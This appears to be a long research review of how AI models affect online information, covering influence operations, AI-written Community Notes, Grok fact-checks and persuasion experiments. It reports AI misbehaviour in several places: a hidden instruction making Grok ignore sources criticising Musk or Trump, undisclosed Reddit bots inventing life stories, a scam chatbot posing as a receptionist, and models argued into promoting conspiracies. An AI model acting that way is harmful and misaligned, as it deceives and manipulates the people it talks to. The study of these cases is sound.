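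The models in that experiment exaggerated both political sides, but they caricatured right-leaning users more. Conservatives could reasonably object to such imitations, though this is a different problem from favoring one side in an answer. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning, but somebody still has to choose the values that replace theirs. The computing professor Jeremy Blackburn told Czopek, "All models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences."

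A developer can also deliberately add a slant without telling anyone. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and had it display its reasoning. The reasoning included an instruction to ignore sources saying Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had made the change thinking it would help, and that the company reversed it once users pointed it out.

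## What the people using the models contribute

A resident complaining about her bus route and a person whose script posts forty such complaints a day could be using the same chatbot, with the same training and guardrails. If only one of their accounts fills up with made-up bribery claims, the model's character can't explain the difference.

AI posts may differ from human posts, and from each other, for two reasons. Models have tendencies that show up whoever is using them. Particular people also use models for particular purposes, and some of those people would have posted much the same things anyway. Both reasons surely apply to some extent, but it is hard to work out how much each contributes.

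### Separating the model from the user

A simple way to write this down is:

outcome = average + model effect + user effect + interaction

The outcome could be the share of posts that are toxic. The model effect is how far a model's posts differ from the average when every kind of user uses it equally. The user effect is how far the posts of one kind of user differ from the average when they use every model equally. The interaction is any difference these two effects don't explain, such as when a model's posts are toxic only when certain kinds of user use it.

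Suppose there are two models, one guarded and one permissive, and two kinds of user, ordinary people and provocateurs. These invented figures show what share of posts is toxic for each combination:

| | Ordinary user | Provocateur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Permissive model | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Average | 1.5% | 12% | 6.75% |

The permissive model is 4.25 points above the overall average, and provocateurs are 5.25 points above it. Adding both differences to the average gives an expected 16.25% for a provocateur using the permissive model. The actual figure is 20%, so the interaction between user type and model adds another 3.75 points.

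Now let people choose. The two groups are the same size, 90% of ordinary users pick the guarded model, and 90% of provocateurs pick the permissive one:

guarded model: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

permissive model: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%

Anyone comparing the two models' posts would find a gap of 16.9 points. If a researcher assigned users to models at random, the gap would be 11% − 2.5% = 8.5 points. About half of the observed gap therefore comes from differences between the users who choose each model.

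The 8.5-point gap also depends on who uses the platform, because it averages a 1-point difference for ordinary users and a 16-point difference for provocateurs. If only 5% of users were provocateurs and people chose models in the same way, the observed gap would be about 6.8 points, while the gap under random assignment would be only 1.75 points. Self-selection would then account for about three-quarters of the observed gap.

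The same problem affects comparisons between AI and human posts. People also choose whether to use a model at all, so comparing the posts partly means comparing the people who posted them. On X, accounts that posted AI-generated misinformation were newer than those that posted other misinformation. On LinkedIn, the heaviest AI users wrote less about politics than the lightest users.

A clean test would randomly assign people different models, let them write whatever they wanted to publish, and score the results. The experiment in which six models imitated X users comes fairly close because it combined different models with the same users' histories. Both the model and the history affected toxicity. But the users were represented only by text in a prompt, so they couldn't switch models, reject a draft or ask for something nastier.

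### What people want from the models

People who make deepfakes often don't intend to deceive anyone. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan 2024, Knight First Amendment Institute) examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, apparently to improve their campaign material in 19 of them. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Journalists in Venezuela presented the news through AI avatars to avoid government retaliation.

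Daepp et al. (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, two places with a lot of online propaganda. In India, they also interviewed influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make it. In both places, deception was neither the main reason people used AI nor the main way AI had an effect. The researchers think the word "deepfake" has led people defending against propaganda to prepare for the wrong things.

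OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam in which a fake dating service, probably run from Cambodia, targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media ads, which they aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, human "mentors" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "missions." The scammers also used ChatGPT to write a daily report estimating how much they could take from each victim in the "kill," their name for the final payment.

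Hardly any of these messages would score as toxic. The receptionist was charming, and the harm came from what the scammers wanted her for.

Some people also sell influence as a service. Anthropic banned an operator who was using Claude to run networks of accounts for several clients, apparently for money rather than out of conviction. In such a case, the political slant of the posts reflects what the clients wanted, not the leanings of the model or the operator.

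### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists, but was part of a Russian-linked influence operation. It operated both with and without a model, so it helps show what a model adds for someone who already wants to mislead. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published from April to November 2023.

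Until September 20, the site copied its stories almost word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories taken largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch partly because the published text contained notes from the model, including a comment that the article "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government." Other notes contained importance scores for source articles, so the operators were apparently using AI to pick stories as well.

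After it started using AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during the busier part of the period before. This comparison leaves out the two months before the switch, when the site had slowed down, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that other changes inside the operation, such as more staff, contributed to the increase. The Hamas attack on Israel on October 7 also gave every news site more to write about.

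**Range.** Before the switch, the site needed articles that already had the right slant. Afterwards it could take a mainstream article and have the model add the slant, or translate a Russian one. The researchers measured range with a topic model, which estimates what share of each article, p, belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of those shares:

entropy = −Σ p × log(p)

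The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is an odd measure of a site's range, because it measures how much individual articles mix topics. A site that published single-topic articles on all 28 topics would score zero. The longer list of sources is better evidence that the site had broadened. The site also wrote more about guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

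**Persuasiveness.** The researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, showed them to American adults, and analyzed 880 people's responses. Articles from both periods made readers considerably more likely to agree with the main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-written ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases. So the operators got more articles with no clear loss of quality, using a model that is now very old. The survey didn't measure whether anyone outside it read the articles.

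Most of the site's AI articles were rewritten news, probably there mainly to make the site look like a newspaper rather than to persuade anyone. Its successes were a dozen or so carefully invented stories, including one that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, including members of the US Congress. A fact-checker who sampled the site's articles at random could have found little wrong with most of them and missed the site's purpose.

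### Accounts, staff and editors

The February threat report from OpenAI includes something close to an experiment in which the model, the user and the prompt all stayed the same. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on X and Telegram, asked ChatGPT for a batch of seven tweets, and six different X accounts each posted one. The most successful got over 150,000 views and the least successful got 57. The accounts behind them had over 600,000 followers and 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that the accounts probably mattered more than the AI text. (The big account also got about 25 views per 100 followers, compared with 7 for the small one, so follower counts may not explain everything. The tweets also differed from one another.)

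In another case in the report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user came back and asked it to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Like the provocateur in the worked example, the user had carried on with a more permissive model or with none. The user's reports mentioned locally run open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

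The refusal may still have weakened the campaign, but there is no way to check. The campaign did badly anyway, and none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. The user's wider unit claimed over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts (less than 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. AI had not made the operation cheap or automated either, as one report mentioned 300 human operators in a single province.

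Since then, at least one operation has done much better. OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 for impact, and few score above 2, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI gave an Iranian campaign a 4 and a Russian one a 5. The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets, though the articles often drew few reactions.

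The Russian operators controlled a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through a fictitious director called Mia Clark. They also spread fake audio clips. In one, an employee of Bolivia's state water company supposedly warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it.

But the center hired real people, who seem not to have known they were working for Russians. Much of what the center published was their own research rather than AI text, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operation with the higher rating therefore got part of its credibility from human work done in good faith.

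Threat reports cover a skewed sample of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. A company also sees only what people do with its own models, so a group that uses only downloaded models may never appear in any report. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its product wasn't the decisive factor, though the tweet example suggests it's right.

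Malicious use of AI is also changing quickly. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen hackers or influence operators gain any breakthrough capability from AI. By May, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move to "industrial-scale application of generative models," although that phrase covers hacking as well as propaganda.

### The argument from limited demand

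Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that if AI mostly makes falsehoods easier to produce, most of the extra ones will go unread. False content was already plentiful and easy to produce, and most of it went unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little of it. A small, active group consumes most of it, typically because they are strong partisans or distrust institutions. Those people can already find all they want, and a larger supply doesn't increase anyone's attention.

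Kapoor and Narayanan consider distribution the real bottleneck. They also argue that successful misinformation targets people who already agree with its message and therefore don't examine it closely, so even a crude edit can work.

Both papers predate the current models, and some of their premises have lasted better than others.

The premise that fakes were already cheap without AI still seems right for a single fake. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that none of the 39 deceptive items in their database would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They cite a count in which simple edits and other "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. Real and edited media still outnumbered AI-generated media in the misleading posts on X that Chrysidis and colleagues studied.

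The premise is weaker for large volumes. At $300 each, a thousand fakes would cost $300,000, which is half the yearly budget of the most ambitious campaign in Rybar's proposals. Russia's Internet Research Agency needed 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week in 2016, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That scale is affordable for a state but not for a small firm. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the disinformation-detection company Alethea, says AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for "a lot more firms" to offer influence operations. So cheap production may change who runs these operations more than how well each one works.

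The distribution premise has held up well on X, where the same batch of tweets got 57 views or 150,000 depending on the account. But it depends on AI doing little to make distribution easier, which is no longer a safe assumption. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Iran's invented journalists got real editors to distribute their content. Ranking systems can also supply an audience to accounts with no followers. Kapwing found that AI slop made up a large share of what YouTube showed to new viewers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that easily made content goes unseen, although slop isn't necessarily false.

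Demand is harder to establish. The argument fits political stories that partisans look for. It fits the AI birthday pictures on Facebook less well, because few people were looking for lonely children to congratulate before the pictures appeared in their feeds. It doesn't fit scams, because people don't want to be scammed, and Kapoor and Narayanan deliberately leave scams out.

Extra supply could also affect people who already see plenty of misinformation. Repeating a claim makes it seem truer, a well-established finding called the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have long exploited this by posting the same message from many accounts, but identical posts are easy to spot. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that a model could reword the message each time, so that many people seem to have reached the same conclusion. New versions of a rumor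 might then still make it more convincing, even if the same partisans read them all.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that persuasion is difficult and that tailoring messages to individuals adds little. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative." It is no longer speculative, because the dating scam worked in roughly this way. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, chatbot conversations were also more persuasive than written messages. Distribution remains a limit here too, because someone has to start the conversation. The scammers had to buy ads, and people in experiments agree to take part.

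They also argue that AI can improve reliable news. Because misinformation is so rare, they say, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before the added misinformation outweighed the added reliable news. The range presumably reflects misinformation making up between 1% and 5% of what people read. If it is 1%, doubling it adds about as much reading as a 1% increase in everything else. The comparison holds for total reading, but the share of misinformation would still nearly double, and an extra accurate weather report doesn't help someone who has just read a false report that the water is about to be cut off.

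Simon, Altay and Mercier say that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets, and that AI could do more damage elsewhere. (Kapoor and Narayanan similarly think their analysis fits polarized, closely fought elections best.) The reports from 2026 give this caveat some support. The Russian operation that OpenAI rated 5 was active in Latin America. Another Russia-linked operation, rated a low 4, placed articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin" on African news sites. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he exists.

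## AI replies and fact-checks in human conversations

AI also answers questions and corrects claims in conversations that people have started. The case that AI improves online information is strongest here. In the best-studied example, X's Community Notes, AI programs write many of the corrections, but people with opposing politics still decide which ones the public sees.

### How a note reaches the public

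Suppose someone posts the bus depot rumor, and a contributor proposes a note linking to the property records. The note then goes through three steps:

1. Other contributors rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
2. An algorithm fits a model to everyone's ratings of every note:

   predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

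3. If the note's helpfulness score is above a threshold, X shows the note under the post. A very low score marks it as not helpful. Anything else stays in a category called "needs more ratings," often for good.

The algorithm uses each rater's past ratings to work out a number that represents their viewpoint. In practice, negative numbers correspond to the political left and positive numbers to the right.

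The last term matters when raters split along political lines. Suppose 16 left-leaning raters call one note helpful and four right-leaning raters call it unhelpful, while seven of ten raters on each side call a second note helpful. The first note has the higher share of helpful ratings, 80% to 70%. But its slant explains the split between left and right, so the model predicts that a rater in the middle would give it only 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the second note.

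The model also pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, so a note needs a fair number of ratings to score high. A note with only four ratings will score low even if all four are positive. According to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, another filter holds back notes whose early support comes mainly from one side.

Community Notes seem to reduce sharing once they appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes and so have an interest in its success, cite a finding that reposts drop by 46% after a post gets a note (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). But notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). If a post would otherwise get 100 reposts, a note that arrives after the 80th prevents about nine of them, while one that arrives after the 20th prevents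 about 37. A fast AI writer could therefore do a lot of good even if its notes were no better than people's.

### Testing an AI note writer

X has accepted notes from AI programs since September 2025. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one of these programs and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. They released the study in April 2026 and have since revised it.

X supplied the program with posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to include left, center and right-leaning outlets, and checked the replies for signs that a post was a joke. GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note. It skipped 29.0% of the posts because they didn't seem misleading and another 6.9% because the evidence was insufficient. For the rest, it wrote a note of under 280 characters with at least one link. Automatic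 checks rejected notes with broken links or opinionated wording. The program never received notes written by people, and X labeled the program's notes as AI-written.

It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from left-leaning raters | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| "Helpful" ratings from neutral raters | 89.6% | 76.8% |
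| "Helpful" ratings from right-leaning raters | 73.1% | 67.5% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Notes marked "not helpful" | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Notes shown to the public | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Raters of every leaning preferred the AI notes, yet X showed a smaller share of them than of human notes. This is probably because AI programs had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while people could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Late notes get fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings.

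Both gaps are smaller between AI and human notes on the same post. When the two appeared within an hour of each other, X showed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones. Raters who judged both kinds of note on the same post rated them equally 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2%.

When AI and humans wrote notes on the same post, the AI notes were about as good as the human ones, and perhaps slightly better. The larger gap in the table barely changes when Li and Bakker leave out the posts that only the AI wrote about, so it doesn't seem to come from the choice of posts. The gap may come partly from who rated which notes, and when.

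The one clear weakness raters found in the AI notes was that some weren't needed. When raters found at least some fault with a note, they called it unnecessary in 36.6% of ratings for AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Often this was because the AI had corrected a joke. The AI also had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

Raters can also be wrong together, so a note they rate "helpful" may be inaccurate. Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI-written note that wrongly said MSNBC's footage of a "No Kings" protest was old. The claim spread before contributors had finished rating the note.

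### Which posts get notes

The choice of posts matters much more in comparisons of all AI notes with all human notes. R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, compared them for September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes, about twice the 8.9% rate for human notes.

But in 17.6% of the human notes, the writer said the post was not misleading. X never shows those notes, and AI programs can't submit them. Leaving them out raises the human figure from 8.9% to about 10.8% (8.9 / 0.824). People also write many notes about cryptocurrency spam, while the AI programs write few.

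Li and Bakker's program also covered a different mix of posts than people did. Video posts made up 49% of those that only the program wrote about, compared with 26% of a sample that only people wrote about. Conspiracy theories were about five times as common in the program's set. Fact-checkers have often already published something on these subjects, and the program did especially well on conspiracy theories and health.

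People also wrote notes on some of the posts the program had skipped. Of the posts it classified as needing no note, 7.8% later got a human-written note that X showed to the public. People wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts it skipped for lack of evidence.

### If AI writers crowd out people

AI's share of notes has grown quickly. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Miller and colleagues report that in June, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes shown.

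AI notes have been described as an addition to human ones. Early evidence supports this, since R Street found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through March 2026. But X's later figures suggest that AI notes have displaced some human ones. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% between September 2025, before AI programs joined, and September 2026. If the Community Writer's share was still 52% in September 2026, people wrote at most 89 notes for every 100 shown a year earlier.

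Readers are still much better off overall, with 186 notes instead of 100. The drop in human notes may also have other causes, because Indicator found that the number of contributors worldwide was already falling in 2025. And people who skip a post because it already has a good AI note can use that time on another post.

The danger is that human note writers will stop contributing altogether. In June, 30% of the posts with a visible note had no AI note, not even a rejected one. Without human writers, many of those posts would presumably have no note. Miller and colleagues say that human notes do well on fast-moving subjects and those that need "nuanced awareness."

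People who stop writing notes might also stop rating them. Of the notes stuck in "needs more ratings," 54% have fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for a note to appear. Software can write more notes, but X shows them only if human raters agree. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) warns that AI writers and Grok's fact-checks could affect people's willingness to take part.

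Since February 2026, X has had Grok draft "collaborative notes" and revise them in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) found that the suggestions improved the notes. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The median collaborative note had just five raters, and 4.8% of the suggestions objected to using AI at all.

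Another worry is that control is concentrated in one company. The owner of X also makes Grok, the model behind the Community Writer, so its model now writes about half of the visible corrections on its own platform. The rating rule protects against slanted notes by requiring support from both sides, but it doesn't protect against bias in which posts get notes, because nobody can rate a note that the program didn't write. The program's code is public, which makes this bias easier to look for, and human writers can fill the gaps if there are enough of them.

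### "@grok is this true?"

People on X can also ask Grok whether a post is true, and it usually answers within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok or a rival bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025.

One study compared verdicts from Grok and Perplexity with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, but the professionals agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a later version of the study, used 188 posts and found a narrower gap, with Grok at 57.9% and the professionals at 59.3%. Because the professionals disagree so often, their verdicts can't be used to measure how often Grok is wrong. It's more worrying that when both bots checked the same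 post, one called it true and the other called it false 13.6% of the time.

The people asking Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse held for Perplexity. But users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. (Earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and ordinary people found the same tendency.)

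*@Grok Is This True?* also reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do. When participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions differed by party, but knowing it came from Perplexity had no such effect. If each party comes to trust its own bot, the bots may do less to bring people's views of reality closer together than Williams and Matthews hope.

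Grok can publicly label a post as true, which is useful and which Community Notes can't do. Wack and Warren examined requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and found that, among the posts it called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. So about half of the doubts that people raised may have been about accurate posts. X had shown a Community Note on only 3.3% of the posts in question. These findings rely on Grok's own verdicts, though a second AI system agreed with 84% of the "true" ones that it could check.

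Grok often gives readers little help in checking its answers. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches. Grok also gave inaccurate and conflicting answers during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok missed some manipulated material in the 2026 war but correctly cited professional fact-checkers in other cases.

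Few people see most AI replies, which limits the effect of both their benefits and their errors. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from spring 2025 and found that its replies typically reached small audiences and that 76.8% of Grok users in the sample used it only once. A Community Note appears under the post for everyone, whereas a Grok reply sits further down the thread.

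### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A longer conversation can do more than a single reply. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic.

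The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, so someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would end up at around 64. The effect was still there two months later, which is rare for a persuasion experiment. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

The approach probably works because it addresses each person's specific doubts. A general article about the moon landings may never mention the photograph that bothers a particular reader, but a model can discuss it. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't depend on people seeing AI as neutral.

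Most participants still believed their theory to some degree afterwards. They had agreed to take part in a study and explain their reasoning, which committed believers on social media may never do. Bobek and colleagues point out that most of this research took place in controlled settings rather than in public threads, where people might hate to be seen losing an argument.

More troublingly, the same method can also increase belief in conspiracies. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss a theory that each participant was unsure about, arguing either for or against it. A version without guardrails raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had nearly the same effect. Participants also rated the model more favorably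 when it argued for the conspiracy.

When told to use only accurate information, the model became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A later conversation could also undo the damage. These results suggest that a model that sticks to accurate claims will mostly help, but its operator has to choose that restriction.

### Nine threads about Thanksgiving

AI replies might also help by keeping a conversation going. Chakraborty and colleagues, whose simulated Reddit threads were much less toxic than the human originals, tested this in November 2026 with 221 students from a marketing course. They assigned the students to nine discussion threads about Thanksgiving. Three threads had no AI, three had generic AI agents, and three had agents with personas. In the AI threads, one agent could reply after every two human comments. The agents had ordinary display names, but the consent form told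 everyone that AI might take part.

| | No AI | Generic AI | Persona AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other participants, per person | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Participants who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Similarity between human comments | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| "Felt heard" (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| "Would take part again" (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

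Most of the improvement in the first row came from the AI agents themselves, which replied to about 67% to 71% of participants. People didn't reply to each other noticeably more often in threads with persona agents, and they did so less often in threads with generic ones. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on whether a reply from software is worth having. For some people it apparently was, since participants in the generic threads felt more heard.

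The replies didn't lead more people to post again, either. About the same share posted twice in all three conditions. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that participants who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and conclude that fast replies keep people in a discussion. But those who stayed on the page longest may have been more likely both to get a quick reply and to post again anyway.

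The most interesting result is that the comments people wrote were less similar in meaning when AI agents took part. The researchers used embeddings to measure similarity within each thread, where lower similarity means a wider range of ideas. People kept returning to football and Friendsgiving without AI, but with it they also talked about games, movies and other holidays. An agent's question about a dog that ate the Thanksgiving dinner can prompt ideas that another list of side dishes wouldn't.

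This evidence is still weak. Comments in the same thread influence each other, so the comparison is effectively between three threads and three others, and one odd early comment could shift a whole thread. For some purposes, going off topic is also a flaw.

The students were earning extra credit and had to post at least once, so the experiment can't show whether AI replies would encourage a nervous newcomer to post. Four days is also too short to show whether people would get tired of the agents or start relying on them to reply. Stuffing rarely makes people angry, so the results may not apply to more contentious topics. In Møller and colleagues' experiment, which included a political topic, people rated some of the AI-assisted discussions as worse.

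### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion, invite others to change their mind, and can award a "delta" to a comment that succeeds. For about four months, from late 2024 to early 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. The community's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content, and nobody there had agreed to take part.

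*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft paper, reports how often three kinds of AI comment earned deltas. Comments based only on the text of the post earned them about 17% of the time. The rate was about 18% for comments that used a second model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on that person's Reddit history. It was about 9% for comments from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, and about 3% for human comments.

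The AI comments were three to six times as successful as the average human comment. The personal profiles added only about one percentage point to the success rate. These results don't mean the AI comments contained better arguments, because many human commenters probably put in little effort and the AI accounts made up personal experiences. One claimed to be a male survivor of rape, another a trauma counselor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Invented life stories can be persuasive because readers assume they happened.

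When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, many members were furious. The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent, sometimes on painful subjects, and had profiled them from their posting histories. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." The researchers had even told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

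The researchers replied that a person had checked every comment for harm before posting it. They also argued that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, and that society needs to know how persuasive hidden AI can be before malicious operators find out. The argument about consent has some merit, since a propagandist wouldn't ask for it either, but much of the question can be studied with volunteers, as Costello and colleagues did. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the work.

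Many of the AI comments were presumably polite and thoughtful, and users credited over a hundred of them with changing their minds. Members still felt cheated, because they had come to argue with other people. Telling everyone that AI may be present avoids that deception but can lead people to mistake humans for AI. In the Thanksgiving threads, where the consent form had mentioned AI, 61% of the students in the all-human discussions thought that at least one participant was an AI.

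## Effects on variety, trust and human participation

Students in the all-human Thanksgiving threads mistook each other for AI, which suggests that AI can affect people even where it isn't used. AI can also make what people write more repetitive. If forty residents each ask a chatbot to improve their letters about the bus route, every letter may get clearer, but the committee may read the same three arguments forty times.

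### Are web pages becoming more alike?

Dolezal and colleagues, whose website study found no clear link between AI text and false claims, also tested whether pages were becoming more alike in meaning. They turned each page into an embedding of 384 numbers. If you picture each list of numbers as an arrow, pages with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows, A and B, line up:

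cosine similarity = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

To get the top part, you multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles. Two unrelated texts score roughly 0.

Pairs of AI pages had an average cosine similarity of 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 for pairs of other pages. Both averages are close to zero, equivalent to angles of about 86 and 87 degrees. Two random AI pages are therefore only very slightly more alike than two random other pages, which have almost nothing in common.

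The effect on the web as a whole is probably smaller still. If 35% of pages contain AI text, about 12% of random pairs (0.35²) consist of two AI pages. If mixed pairs are no more alike than human pairs, average similarity across all pairs rises from 0.0526 to 0.0547, or 4%.

Pages were more similar to each other in months with more AI text (ρ = 0.47, p = 0.004). But AI's share of text rose for most of the study, so anything else that changed steadily over those years would also correlate with it.

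Differences in topic could also explain much of the gap in similarity between AI and human pages. Suppose that two pages on the same topic have a similarity of 0.40, and two pages on different topics have a similarity of 0.03. If human pages are spread evenly over 16 topics, their average similarity is 0.053. If AI pages are spread evenly over only nine, their average is 0.071. These invented numbers reproduce the gap almost exactly, even though AI pages on a given topic are no more alike than human pages on that topic. AI text is much more common on .com pages than on .edu or .gov pages, so AI and human pages probably do differ in topic. Comparing AI and human pages on the same topics would show how much of the gap remains.

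The difference in tone is much larger, with AI pages averaging 0.70 for positive sentiment and other pages 0.34. Topic may matter here too, since businesses usually describe their own services positively. The classifier also scored only the first 500 characters of each page, where a business tends to welcome its customers. Still, AI comments were also more positive than human ones in the simulated Reddit threads, where both responded to the same posts.

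The tests for style, links and padding found no significant change:

| Possible change | Measure | Correlation with AI text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages more alike in meaning | Cosine similarity | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| More positive pages | Sentiment classifier | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| More uniform style | Shared three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Fewer links | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
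| More padding | How much software can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |

The style result is weak evidence that style hasn't changed. With 33 months of data, the 95% interval for the style correlation runs from about −0.11 to 0.54, so it could be as strong as the correlation for meaning.

The measures are also crude. Comparing three-character sequences detects shared words and word endings, but not a shared habit of ending every paragraph with a moral. The paper's results section, however, describes the style measure as a comparison of embeddings. Compression software detects repeated strings, so it would mostly miss a page that made the same point three times in different words.

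### What rewriting removes

Zhivar Sourati and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, in which style became less varied but meaning changed little. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they analyzed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories and political speeches, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human-written ones. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. In 87% of cases, the new version scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original.

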